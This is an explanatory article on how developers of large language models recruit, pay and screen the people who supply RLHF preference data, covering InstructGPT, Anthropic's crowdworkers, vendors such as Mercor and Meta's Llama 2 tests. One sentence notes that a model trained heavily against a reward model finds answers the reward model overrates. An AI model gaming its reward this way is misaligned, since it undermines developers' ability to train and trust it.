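# How developers of large language models select the people who provide preference data

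## What preference annotators do, and why their selection matters

A large language model first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. It can then continue a document, but it does not reliably answer questions well or refuse dangerous requests. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic therefore train it further, partly using human judgment. People read two or more answers to the same request and mark the best one. Those paid to do this are annotators, though companies also call them labelers, raters, crowdworkers, AI trainers or tutors. Their choices are preference data. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer uses this data to build an automatic measure of answer quality and then trains the language model to score well on it.

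A developer may recruit annotators itself or pay a vendor to recruit and manage them. Either way, someone sets the entry conditions, writes the guidelines (the instructions on what counts as a better answer) and decides whose work to keep. The fullest first-hand accounts of this process date from 2019 to 2023. They describe models that developers have since replaced, and companies have documented their later practice in much less detail.

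### From one comparison to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a public research dataset of people's judgments on model answers. Models were asked who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, then added that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The participant preferred GPT-4's answer.

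The record of this comparison shows the prompt, the two answers and which one the participant chose, but does not include the participant's reason. The participant may have known that Zuma had left office, or may have liked the answer's length or caution. Someone who did not follow South African politics might have made the same choice on style alone, and on another prompt that person would choose an answer that was well written but wrong.

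Developers have annotators write ideal answers, usually for an earlier stage of training. They also collect comparisons because it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, as Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF. Comparisons also help with qualities such as tone and politeness, which have no single correct version to write down. However, a choice between two answers is only relative, since the annotator picks one even if both are wrong.

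The task varies. For InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, annotators ranked four to nine answers at a time, which gave between six and 36 pairs per ranking. Anthropic's early workers held live conversations with a model, chose between two answers at each turn, and continued from the one they chose. In a separate task, they tried to provoke harmful answers and picked the worse of the two. They could also mark how strongly they preferred an answer, but Anthropic dropped the weakest preferences and counted the rest equally.

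The developer next trains a reward model, which predicts how highly annotators would rate an answer. It is usually a copy of a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, the reward. The Bradley-Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952, connects those numbers to choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

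Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. The probability that an annotator prefers A is the logistic function of r(A) − r(B), which is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. If A's reward is one point higher, the probability is 73%. Two points give 88% and three give 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to every reward would not change any prediction, and a reward is not an absolute grade.

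Training starts with poor reward estimates and corrects them pair by pair. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the annotator's choice, whether or not that choice was right. If the chosen answer's reward was already one point higher than the other's, the penalty is 0.31. If it was one point lower, the penalty is 1.31, and training adjusts the rewards more strongly toward the annotator's choice.

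In the last step, the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, because with enough training it will find answers that the reward model overrates. OpenAI used 31,000 prompts without human labels for this stage of InstructGPT, so the annotators influenced this stage only through the reward model. A newer method, direct preference optimization, fits the language model directly to the comparisons without a separate reward model, but it needs the same kind of data from the same kind of people.

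### How few people it can take

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, who had to pass a screening test before doing paid production work. They ranked answers to 33,000 prompts, and to save money OpenAI had most comparisons judged by just one contractor each. The effect on the model was large, as annotators preferred the answers of a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

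Anthropic's early data came from an even narrower group. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that roughly 20 of their most prolific crowdworkers had produced about 80% of the data. They reviewed these workers, mainly on the quality and variety of their conversations, and kept a list of those they wanted to continue working with. Workers were thus selected by output before anyone at Anthropic looked at their work. Every comparison in the dataset carries the same weight, so a worker's influence on the data is proportional to the number they complete.

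A small group of annotators need not have unusual preferences. Ouyang and colleagues divided their annotators into five groups, trained reward models on data from four of them, and tested the models on the fifth. The models predicted the left-out group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. This small drop suggests that the models had learned more than personal quirks. But the left-out annotators had gone through the same hiring process, so the experiment provides little evidence about people whom OpenAI would never have recruited.

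The choice of annotators also matters more generally because the Bradley-Terry formula uses one reward function for everybody. As Liu and colleagues note, this in effect assumes that all annotators share the same underlying preferences. If 60% of a pool prefers a blunt answer to a gentle one, the best-fitting reward puts the blunt answer 0.41 points ahead, and training pushes the language model toward bluntness. The other 40% affect only the size of that gap. A pool with the opposite split would push the model toward gentleness.

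Careless annotators add noise to the reward model without pulling it toward any view of their own. Some statisticians model this by multiplying the difference in reward between two answers by a reliability number for each annotator. If the true difference is two points, an annotator with reliability 1 picks the better answer 88% of the time, one with reliability 0.25 picks it 62% of the time, and one with reliability 0 picks it 50% of the time. Tests that screen out careless annotators are fairly uncontroversial, but a simple test of whether someone's answers match everyone else's will also exclude attentive people with unusual preferences.

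Other people's preferences also influence the model. Ouyang and colleagues list OpenAI's researchers, who wrote the guidelines and answered questions in a shared chat room, and the customers whose prompts made up most of the data.

### Agreement and chance

The usual first check on annotators is the agreement rate: the share of items on which two people, or an annotator and a researcher, make the same choice. For InstructGPT's annotators it was about 73%. That figure flatters them somewhat, since two people who never read the answers would still agree on half of all pairs. A common correction is kappa:

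kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

Kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the annotators achieved. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. For pairs of answers, chance agreement is 0.50, so 73% agreement gives a kappa of (0.73 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.46. Agreement of 46% would be below chance on pairs, but when annotators pick the best of four answers, chance agreement is only 0.25, and kappa is (0.46 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.28.

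Both calculations assume that careless annotators would spread their choices evenly. Cohen's kappa, the standard version for two people, instead estimates chance agreement from how often each person picked each option. If both annotators choose the first answer on the screen 80% of the time, they will agree on 68% of pairs by habit alone (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), and observed agreement of 73% gives a kappa of only about 0.16.

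Kappa cannot show why people disagree. An agreement rate of 73% would arise if every annotator had the same view of every pair but made mistakes 16% of the time, or if annotators agreed completely on 46% of pairs and were evenly split, for good reasons, on the rest. The developer needs better screening or training in the first case, and has to decide whose view should count in the second.

### What annotators are for

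The choice of annotators depends on why the developer is asking them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three possible roles. The first is extension, in which annotators apply the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time to look at, and the designers may overrule them freely. The second is evidence, in which annotators provide information the designers lack, about facts or public opinion. The third is authority, in which annotators have standing to settle a question because they represent the wider population, much as a legislature does, and the designers owe their decision some deference even when they disagree.

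Each role calls for different people and checks. One common check is the gold item, a task whose answer the developer sets in advance to test annotators.

| Role | Whom to select | How to check them | How to combine several judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to choose as the designers would | Gold items written by the designers; agreement between annotators | Majority choice is usually enough |
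| Evidence about facts | People with expertise in the subject | Agreement between annotators | Majority choice is usually enough |
| Evidence about public opinion | A representative pool, or people who read public opinion well | Neither gold items nor agreement | Keep the share of people behind each answer |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Neither gold items nor agreement | Needs a separate argument about fairness |

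The scheme is useful in practice because it rules out certain combinations of selection methods. For example, if a developer recruits a representative sample and then removes everyone who disagrees with its researchers, the sample is no longer representative. Disagreement counts as an error under extension, where annotators are meant to apply the researchers' judgment, but it is part of the result in a study of public opinion.

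Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension, which fits the OpenAI researchers' statement that they were aligning the model partly to their own preferences. But OpenAI selected annotators both for agreement with its researchers and for the ability to recognise content that different groups find sensitive, and the second criterion looks more like evidence. Coyne classes Anthropic's 2022 project as evidence because it let workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. That is reasonable, but it leaves open what the workers were giving evidence of. About 20 prolific workers are not a sample of public opinion. Anthropic seems to have wanted people with good judgment, and it used writing ability as a sign of that.

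Authority is the hardest role to find in practice. Coyne's two examples are methods researchers have proposed for giving chosen groups more weight, not accounts of a developer hiring a workforce. Annotators also work for the company, so it is unclear how they could bind it. Coyne replies that organisations can create bodies that operate at arm's length, as governments do with independent agencies. A company could do this in principle, but it would have to give up the power to discard answers it disliked.

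Coyne recommends asking different people for different kinds of judgment, instead of asking one pool for an overall verdict. People with medical knowledge would judge whether a drug dose is correct, a pool that reflects the community would judge whether quoting an offensive lyric is acceptable, and the designers could decide by their own taste whether the model sounds excited or neutral. This would cost more than a single pool. Someone would also have to decide how much weight to give each kind of judgment when they conflict. Coyne acknowledges this problem, which also exists with a single overall verdict but is harder to see there.

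### Human comparisons in 2026

RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. For mathematics and programming, developers can often reward a model through automatic checks, such as comparing its answer with a known solution. These checks avoid the noise of human opinion, but they work only for qualities a program can verify. That excludes tone, helpfulness and much of safety, so Liu and colleagues treat automatic checking as a complement to RLHF.

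AI-generated feedback is a more direct substitute for annotators' work, because a language model can also compare two answers. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, the judging model follows written principles. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (revised November 2026), estimates that one human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while one from a leading AI model costs less than a cent. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data are noisy with little systematic bias, while AI data are consistent but carry the judging model's biases throughout. Some research finds that it works best to have people judge the difficult comparisons and a model judge the rest.

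Rubrics are the newest of these tools. A rubric breaks quality into criteria for a given prompt. If the prompt asks for five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibit, one criterion might be that the answer suggests exactly five, and another that it is clearly written. A language model then checks each answer against the criteria, and the results become the reward. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes training with criteria written by experts. In other projects a language model writes the criteria, often from a reference answer, and *JudgmentBench* (2026) notes that these are commonly assumed to be about as informative as an expert's. When experts write the criteria, choosing them raises the same questions as choosing annotators for factual evidence.

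Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) states that most providers still depend heavily on RLHF and disclose little about the process. In *Lecture 7*, a 2026 course lecture, Lambert adds that leading developers treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, which would give them a reason to say little about the people who produce it.

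## Where developers find annotators

Developers have found annotators among their own staff and users, on freelance sites and open crowd platforms, and through vendors. In 2022 papers, OpenAI and Anthropic named the platforms they had used. Most information about 2025 and 2026 comes from vendors, journalists and annotators, and it covers Mercor much better than other vendors.

The channels differ mainly in how much of the hiring the developer does itself. These are the usual arrangements, though a project can depart from them:

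| Channel | Who sets the entry conditions | Who pays the annotator | Who deals with the annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own staff | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Freelance sites, such as Upwork | The developer | The developer, through the site | The developer |
| Crowd platforms, such as Mechanical Turk | The developer, partly using the platform's own ratings | The developer, through the platform | Often nobody, unless the developer makes contact |
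| Vendors, including marketplaces for professionals | The vendor, to the developer's order | The vendor | The vendor |
| Users of the product | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |

### Researchers and employees

A developer has the closest control over preference data when its own researchers judge the answers, because they decide what counts as a better answer. But they do not have time to judge many. The dataset that Bai and colleagues assembled at Anthropic in 2022 contains about 162,000 comparisons. At an assumed two minutes each, one person would need 5,400 hours, or about three years of full-time work, to judge them all. Anthropic's researchers judged about 320, to see how often they agreed with the crowdworkers.

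Employed annotators can do far more of this work, and they can ask the researchers questions directly. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, write that major developers employ full-time teams to label preference data, and that the cost of expert annotators limits how large this can grow. A salaried team is also hard to change, so a developer that needs chemists one month and architects the next will probably look outside the company.

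### Upwork and Mechanical Turk

In a 2022 project, Anthropic compared two outside channels, Upwork and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and published the comparison, which developers rarely do. On Upwork, clients hire individual freelancers and can pay them by the hour. On Mechanical Turk, clients post small tasks at a fixed price, and any worker who meets the posted conditions can take one.

Anthropic opened its task to Mechanical Turk workers who lived in the United States and held the platform's "master" qualification, which Amazon awards based on past work. It had also tried the general and international workforce. Spot checks suggested that these workers' data was considerably worse, but Bai and colleagues did not study the difference systematically. Anthropic hired a second group on Upwork and did similarly little vetting.

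It found that very good conversations were easier to encourage on Upwork, because of the hourly pay. Mechanical Turk workers were much faster, and they produced about 80% of the data. (The 20 or so most prolific workers also accounted for about 80%, but that is a separate figure.)

The form of payment probably explains much of this. A worker paid a fixed price per conversation halves their hourly earnings by spending ten minutes on it instead of five, while a worker paid by the hour loses nothing by taking care. Under per-task pay, a slow model also reduces hourly earnings. At one stage Anthropic had its system generate several candidate answers, most often 16, and show workers the ones its reward model scored highest. This slowed each conversation, workers complained, and Anthropic raised the price it paid. Anthropic heard about the problem because it had invited its preferred workers to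 a Slack channel and wrote to them by email, which is more contact than the platform requires.

A slower workforce would have delayed Anthropic's training, because in the last phase of the project the company updated its models roughly every week for about five weeks, using fresh comparisons each time. It collected 22,000 comparisons this way.

The quality of the judgments is harder to assess. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on about 63% of comparisons (a kappa of 0.26 if chance agreement is 50%), which Bai and colleagues call poor compared with OpenAI's results. This figure is an average over all the crowdworkers, so it doesn't show whether hourly pay led to better judgments or only to better conversations. Workers also often preferred answers containing web links that did not work. Anthropic had told them that lying is not helpful, but did not expect them to do much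 fact-checking.

### Vendors

OpenAI found its InstructGPT contractors on Upwork and through the vendor Scale AI, and it also used Lionbridge, a translation and data company, in earlier research on human feedback. Upwork and Mechanical Turk sell access to workers, whereas a vendor sells finished data. The developer describes the data it wants, and the vendor finds, pays and manages the workers.

*You Could Be Next* (Dzieza, 2026), an investigation for The Verge and New York Magazine, describes how developers get annotators through vendors, based on interviews with more than 30 workers and with people in the industry. A developer finds that its model is weak at chemistry and pays a vendor for chemistry data. The vendor recruits chemists, who produce a first batch and then stop while the developer tests its effect on the model. If the developer continues, it often asks for something slightly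 different. If the new tasks take longer than the vendor budgeted for, the vendor cuts pay or tells people to work faster. The developer may also decide that it wants only organic chemists, in which case everyone else leaves the project, or it may switch to another vendor.

The developer sets the subject and the standard, and the vendor turns them into hiring conditions, pay and deadlines. The developer gets a workforce it can expand or drop within days, since the annotators are independent contractors and the vendor has promised them nothing. But the developer relies on the vendor to pass on its instructions properly, and the vendor may know little about what the developer needs. A senior employee of one data company told Dzieza that its customers "want to keep us in the dark", partly because they are shopping around and partly because they do not yet know what data they need.

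More than one company can stand between a developer and its annotators. In early 2024, Scale AI asked Mercor for 1,200 software engineers, according to *How AI Startups Like Mercor Are Capitalizing on the AI Data Boom*, a news digest from Feedbagel. Vendors also recruit under other names. Surge AI's annotators, for example, work on a platform named Data Annotation Tech.

A developer that shares a vendor with its competitors risks revealing its models' weaknesses to them through the data it orders. In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of the vendor Scale AI for $14.3 billion and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that some customers then stopped working with Scale, and suggested that Mercor's rapid growth came partly from those customers.

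### Marketplaces for professionals

Three 19-year-olds founded Mercor in 2023 to match overseas engineers with technology companies, using interviews conducted by an AI. So many AI developers asked it for professionals to produce training data that it made this its main business. It charges a flat percentage of what the customer pays. Its rivals include Turing, Micro1, Alignerr and a division of Handshake, a job site for students and graduates. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) calls such platforms "labor middlemen" for companies like OpenAI and Meta. These marketplaces now differ little from the older vendors, since Scale AI and Surge AI advertise professionals too.

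A company's network of annotators can be much larger than its active workforce. Riley's *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (November 2026) put Mercor's network at more than 5 million experts. In March, Dzieza had reported the company's statement that about 30,000 professionals worked on its platform each week. Even allowing for growth between those dates, only a small fraction of the network can have been working at any one time. Scale AI claims more than 700,000 people with degrees, but that figure also gives little indication of how many are working. *College Grads Are Pursuing a New Career Path*, Slashdot's summary of Bloomberg reporting from July 2025, says Handshake recruited more than 1,000 AI trainers in six months for what it described as the top five AI laboratories.

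### One route into Mercor

Dzieza follows a pseudonymous worker, Katya, who had signed on with Mercor by November 2025. She had been a freelance journalist and then worked in content marketing. On LinkedIn she saw an advertisement from a company named Crossing Hurdles for copywriting jobs starting at $45 an hour. The link took her to Mercor, which asked her for an on-camera interview with an AI named Melvin. She found this suspicious and closed the page. A few weeks later, still out of work, she received an invitation to apply, looked the company up and did the interview.

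Melvin, which had a male voice and no face, asked Katya specific questions about her résumé. Contrary Research, which writes company profiles for investors, describes the standard interview as a structured video session of about 20 minutes. Katya then heard nothing for a few weeks, until Mercor emailed her a job offer. To accept, she had to agree to a background check, install monitoring software on her computer and sign a contract, which she did at once.

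Mercor added her to a Slack channel where hundreds of people were writing prompts, ideal answers and rubrics. Managers referred to the customer only as "the client", and nobody told her what the project was for. The work stopped after two days, and a few days later a supervisor announced that the project was over. Mercor then offered her work rating conversations between chatbots and what seemed to be real users, many of them apparently practising English in Malaysia and Vietnam. The offer came at 6:30 on a Sunday evening, with an introductory call 45 minutes later.

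These projects produced rubrics and ratings rather than choices between two answers. But the hiring steps came before Mercor assigned her to a project, so an annotator for preference data could plausibly go through the same ones. Some projects add a task-based test.

Mercor chose Katya partly on her résumé and interview. Working conditions also narrowed the pool, because people with steady jobs or people unwilling to install monitoring software would probably have dropped out. Katya has applied for dozens of Mercor projects and got three, a ratio Dzieza describes as normal. Ruth Fowler, a screenwriter whose account appears on Longreads, was hired for and fired from seven projects on four platforms between February and April 2026. Such rapid turnover favours people who can wait between projects and start at short notice.

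Advertising also affects who applies. Mercor pays several hundred dollars for a successful referral, and some people promote the company so heavily that several Reddit forums have banned any mention of it. One screenwriter found Mercor through a link a colleague had posted in a Writers Guild of America Facebook group. Because such referrals spread among colleagues, they could fill a project with people who have similar backgrounds. Other advertisements are so general that applicants may not know what the work is. *Remote Professionals & Specialists* (Frisina, 2026) advertised Mercor to people in all industries and at all levels of experience, and described the work as remote jobs with global companies without mentioning AI training.

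A client may know a good deal about an annotator who does not know the client's identity. A class-action suit alleges that Mercor shared background checks with its partners and data from contractors' computers with its clients, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices and contractors data handling*. Mercor says it strongly disputes the claims.

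### Why professional experience became a criterion

In 2022 Anthropic wanted people who could write well and hold an interesting conversation. By 2025 vendors were advertising for lawyers, bankers, doctors, chefs and private investigators. Dzieza traces the change to industry worries around the start of 2025 that progress had slowed. Training on general annotators' ratings had produced chatbots that sounded clever but were too unreliable to be useful. Programming was the exception, because code could be checked automatically. Developers wanted similar checks for work such as financial analysis, so they began paying professionals to write rubrics for it.

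Developers have a sensible reason to want experts, since a general annotator may not notice that a clearly written answer about tax law is wrong. Anthropic's crowdworkers made a small mistake of this kind when they preferred answers with dead links. Professionals can also be skilled at judging text. The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* points out that journalists already assess whether a text is clear and accurate as part of their editorial work.

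Developers also select people for having worked at particular kinds of firm, because they want knowledge that companies keep to themselves. Zeff (2025), in *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won't share*, reports that Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, said developers hire former employees of investment banks, consultancies and law firms because the firms are reluctant to help automate their own business.

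A weak labour market made annotators easier to recruit. In July 2025 Bloomberg linked graduates' interest in AI training work to cuts in federal research funding and a shortage of entry-level jobs. In August 2025 Handshake found that job postings on its site had fallen by more than 16% in a year, while applications per posting had risen by 26%. Many of the workers Dzieza interviewed had lost work that they believed AI had taken over.

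Vendors have a commercial reason to publicize the professionals they recruit, and Surge AI advertises Supreme Court litigators and platinum-selling musicians. But people hired for their profession often do work that makes little use of it. A graphic designer joined Mercor and ended up tagging the contents of Instagram videos for Meta. In *I Work in Hollywood*, a screenwriter describes grading a chatbot's answers to personal questions, including "Am I lovable?", from 1 to 5. The screenwriter's managers nevertheless told the team that their creative skills were invaluable.

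Confidentiality may also lead vendors to rely more on credentials. Annotators usually cannot name the developer they worked for or describe the tasks in any detail, so a good annotator has little evidence of that work to show the next vendor, who can more easily check a degree or a former employer.

### Pay

Vendors use pay to attract people who would not otherwise consider the work. In July 2025 Bloomberg found rates of $30 to $160 an hour for graduates with specialised knowledge. Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*, a summary of a Bloomberg report from November 2025, says that Mercor advertised $20 to $185 an hour for roles from medical secretary to film director, and that Surge offered start-up chief executives and venture capitalists up to $1,000 an hour. Mercor has paid poets $150 an hour, according to Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of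 Knowledge Work*. By October 2026 recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

Most of these are advertised rates, and an annotator's income also depends on how many hours of work are available. Dzieza met a playwright who earned $10,000 a month and a linguist who had gone five months without a project. Nearly all the workers in that investigation said pay fell and deadlines shortened as projects went on. Katya's third project was almost the same as her first, but the task was harder and paid $8 less an hour.

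A pay cut can also change who the annotators are. About 5,000 people were tagging videos for Meta at $21 an hour when Mercor closed the project in November 2025. Mercor then invited them to do the same job for $16, which was below the minimum wage in California and some other states. A supervisor wrote that Mercor would not actively recruit in those states, though people already on the project could stay. New annotators would therefore come mostly from places with lower minimum wages. This matters little for tagging videos, but on a project about political or cultural questions, the same rule would give the developer a different sample of opinion.

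### Whether interviews and credentials identify good annotators

To find out whether its interviews work, a vendor would have to compare interview scores with the quality of people's later annotation, and hire some low-scoring candidates to see how they do. The figures that vendors advertise, such as network size and the share of people with degrees, do not measure how well interviews predict annotation quality.

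Evidence from automated hiring in general gives some reason for doubt. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?*, from July 2026, tested two AI recruitment platforms and found that the same algorithm gave identical CVs different scores on different attempts. The algorithm also scored generic AI-written CVs above CVs written by people, even when the AI versions left out obvious information. The tests used CVs, not interviews, and did not involve annotators. But inconsistent scoring limits how well any selection method can predict performance. A score's correlation with later performance cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability (the correlation between repeated scores for the same candidates). If the reliability is 0.5, the correlation with performance is at most 0.71 and may be much lower.

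Anthropic's choice of workers for their writing is more relevant, but it is also weak evidence. The 63% agreement rate neither supports nor refutes the guess that good writers judge answers well. Anthropic had no comparison group of poor writers, and some of the disagreement may have been legitimate, since workers applied their own idea of "helpful".

Coyne proposes asking different people for different kinds of judgment, which suggests that credentials help with specialist facts and much less with tone or personal advice. Even for specialist facts, developers can't tell from credentials whether an annotator will read the two hundredth answer as carefully as the first.

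### Which developers use which vendors

Much of the recent direct confirmation came from a security breach. In spring 2026, hackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a widely used open-source library, and used it to break into Mercor. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reported that Meta had suspended its work with the company and that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating. OpenAI kept its projects going while it checked whether its datasets had leaked, according to Benzinga's *Meta halts work with Mercor after major breach*. Later that year, The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* listed the customers Mercor had named to potential investors.

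| Developer | Where it found workers | Basis | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Upwork, Scale AI | OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT | 2022 |
| Anthropic | Mechanical Turk, Upwork | Bai and colleagues | 2022 |
| Meta | Mercor | A Meta spokesman confirmed that it had paused the work | April 2026 |
| OpenAI | Mercor | Press reports that its projects continued after the breach | April 2026 |
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Reflection AI, Thinking Machines Lab | Mercor | Mercor's statements to potential investors | 2026 |

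Anthropic declined to comment on the breach, so the evidence for its link with Mercor comes from Mercor and press reports. None of these sources says which model a vendor's workers helped train or how much of their work was preference data.

Mercor and its customers depend on each other. About 91% of Mercor's $614 million in gross revenue in the first half of 2026 came from companies that build AI models. Losing one large customer would hurt Mercor, which gives such a customer some power to demand particular people or methods. Several competing developers also rely on Mercor, and one breach put the training methods of all of them at risk. Riley reports that Mercor's new funding is meant to expand its business to companies outside AI, and The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor is also seeking Chinese AI developers as clients.

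### Users

A developer can also collect preferences from its own users. OpenAI occasionally shows ChatGPT users two answers to the same question and asks which is better. As Cai and Li point out, the user is often the best judge because they know what the answer was for. A paid annotator who reads a stranger's question about a relationship has to guess at details the stranger left out.

A developer that collects comparisons from its product's users gets an enormous number of them at almost no cost, but gives up nearly all control. The annotators are whichever users bother to click, and they have no reason to read both answers carefully. The developer also cannot run the usual checks, because it cannot insert gold items among questions that users write themselves or make users judge the same pair twice.

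Cai and Li propose a way to identify careless users after the fact. The developer takes the two answers from two different models, one of which is known to be better on average. Attentive users will choose the better model's answers more often than not, and users who click at random will choose them half the time:

P(user picks the better model's answer) = 1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

Here μ is the share of comparisons in which an attentive user would prefer the better model, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full attention. If μ is 0.7, a fully attentive user picks the better model 70% of the time, and one with an η of 0.5 picks it 60% of the time. An algorithm estimates each user's η from their choices, and the developer trains only on data from users who score above a threshold. In Cai and Li's numerical experiments, filtering the data this way improved the resulting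 models.

The method needs a fairly long record for each user. Over 20 comparisons, about 6% of users who click at random will pick the better model at least 14 times, which is the average for a fully attentive user. The method also needs a separate estimate of μ, the rate at which a fully attentive user picks the better model. A user who picks the better model 60% of the time could be fully attentive with μ at 0.6 or mostly careless with μ at 1, and the developer cannot tell which from the clicks alone. Cai and Li suggest estimating μ by having engineers or language experts judge a few dozen pairs, so the developer still has to choose some annotators.

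The harder problem is that the basic version assumes the same μ for everybody. A user who reads every answer closely but prefers the weaker model's shorter, plainer style will look careless, and the filter will remove them. Cai and Li suggest grouping users or taking their prompts into account when this assumption fails. That should help when people ask about different subjects, but it will help with differences in taste only if people in the same group happen to have similar tastes.

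## How candidates are tested before they start

Developers can test paid annotators, unlike users, before they provide any preference data. In the usual screening test, candidates answer questions that the developer's researchers have already answered, and the developer counts how often the answers match. OpenAI and Meta described such tests in 2022 and 2023. Chalkidis (*Decoding Alignment*, 2025) searched the public documentation of six model families and found no description of how either company had chosen annotators for later models, up to GPT-5 and Llama 4.

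### OpenAI's four criteria

Earlier research on RLHF for language models had mostly dealt with summaries. InstructGPT's annotators would instead read whatever customers had typed, some of it sensitive, so Ouyang and colleagues wanted people who were alert to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting potentially harmful answers. They scored candidates on four criteria.

In the first test, the researchers and the candidates each marked the sensitive items in a set of prompts and answers. Sensitive text was anything that could provoke strong negative feelings, such as toxic, sexual, violent, judgmental or political text. Next, candidates ranked several answers to real customers' prompts by overall quality, and the researchers compared these rankings with their own. Candidates also wrote answers to a few sensitive prompts that called for nuance, and the researchers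 rated each answer from 1 to 7 and averaged the ratings. Finally, candidates answered the question, "For what topics or cultural groups are you comfortable identifying sensitive speech?"

OpenAI asked this last question because it wanted a team that could collectively recognise offensive text on a wide range of subjects, but it could not legally hire contractors by demographic group. The answers therefore helped it assemble a team as much as judge individuals. A candidate with ordinary scores might be worth hiring if nobody else knew which words insult a particular religious minority. But candidates were assessing themselves, and a confident person could list many groups without being able to recognise an insult to any of them.

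The researchers set soft cutoffs of 75% agreement on flagging sensitive text, 75% agreement on rankings, and 6 out of 7 for written answers. Using anonymised results, they chose people who did well on these three criteria and on a self-assessment. Because the self-assessment had no objective score, they made the final choice subjectively.

The 75% figure means different things in the two agreement tests. On rankings, it is halfway between guessing and perfect agreement, which is a demanding standard. In OpenAI's earlier work on summaries, researchers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so a strict 75% cutoff on equally ambiguous material would have excluded some of them.

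The difficulty of the flagging test depends on what share of the items are sensitive, which OpenAI did not publish. If one item in five is sensitive, a candidate who flags nothing agrees with the researchers 80% of the time and passes. Measuring kappa would reveal the problem, since this candidate would score zero.

The screening also fits the later work imperfectly. OpenAI selected annotators for their ability to detect sensitive text, but told them to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness when producing the training data. For the final evaluations, it told the same team to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. Their ability to detect sensitive text probably mattered more in those evaluations, and when they separately labeled each answer for things like violent content or harmful advice.

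### Llama 2's four tests

Meta collected preference data on a much larger scale. For Llama 2, a family of models it released in 2023, it gathered more than 1.4 million comparisons. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *LLAMA 2*, list four tests for annotators:

| Test | Content | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Grammar, reading comprehension and writing style, in three timed parts lasting 50 minutes in all | 90% on the first part to continue, then an average of 4 on the other two |
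| 2 | 42 questions covering sensitive topics, ranking answers and two pieces of answer writing | Agreement with Meta's criteria on 80% of answers, and 4 out of 5 for the writing |
| 3 | 31 questions, some on grading single answers and some on ranking several answers to one prompt | Agreement with Meta's team on more than 26 questions |
| 4 | Written answers to at least six of 18 prompts | An average above 4 |

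The grammar and reading questions in the first test had little to do with opinions about what makes a good chatbot. The second and third tests measured agreement with Meta. In the fourth, Meta's staff read each answer and decided whether the candidate was ready for production work.

The annotators who compared answers may not have had to take these tests. Meta also employed people to write model answers, and Chalkidis links all of the tests to that job and says nobody outside Meta knows whether preference annotators took them. This doubt is reasonable, because the fourth test is entirely about writing and much of the surrounding appendix concerns written answers. However, Meta begins the appendix by saying that it covers both groups, and introduces the tests as a way to select people for its "different data collection tasks". The second and third tests also include ranking, which someone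 hired only to write answers would not need to do. Meta therefore probably used at least those two for preference annotators. Writing ability was also somewhat useful for preference annotators, because they wrote the prompts whose answers they compared.

### What a pass mark does

Meta's third test is simple enough to show how a pass mark affects who gets hired. A candidate had to agree with the team on at least 27 of 31 questions, or 87%. Suppose that a candidate would agree with the team on a share p of all possible questions of this kind, and that each answer is independent of the others. The chance of passing is then

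P(pass) = sum, for k from 27 to 31, of C(31, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(31 − k)

where C(31, k) is the number of ways to choose which k questions the candidate and the team agree on. This is an illustrative calculation, not something Meta published, and it gives these results:

| Candidate's underlying agreement with the team | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 73% | 5% |
| 80% | 23% |
| 85% | 49% |
| 90% | 81% |
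| 95% | 98% |

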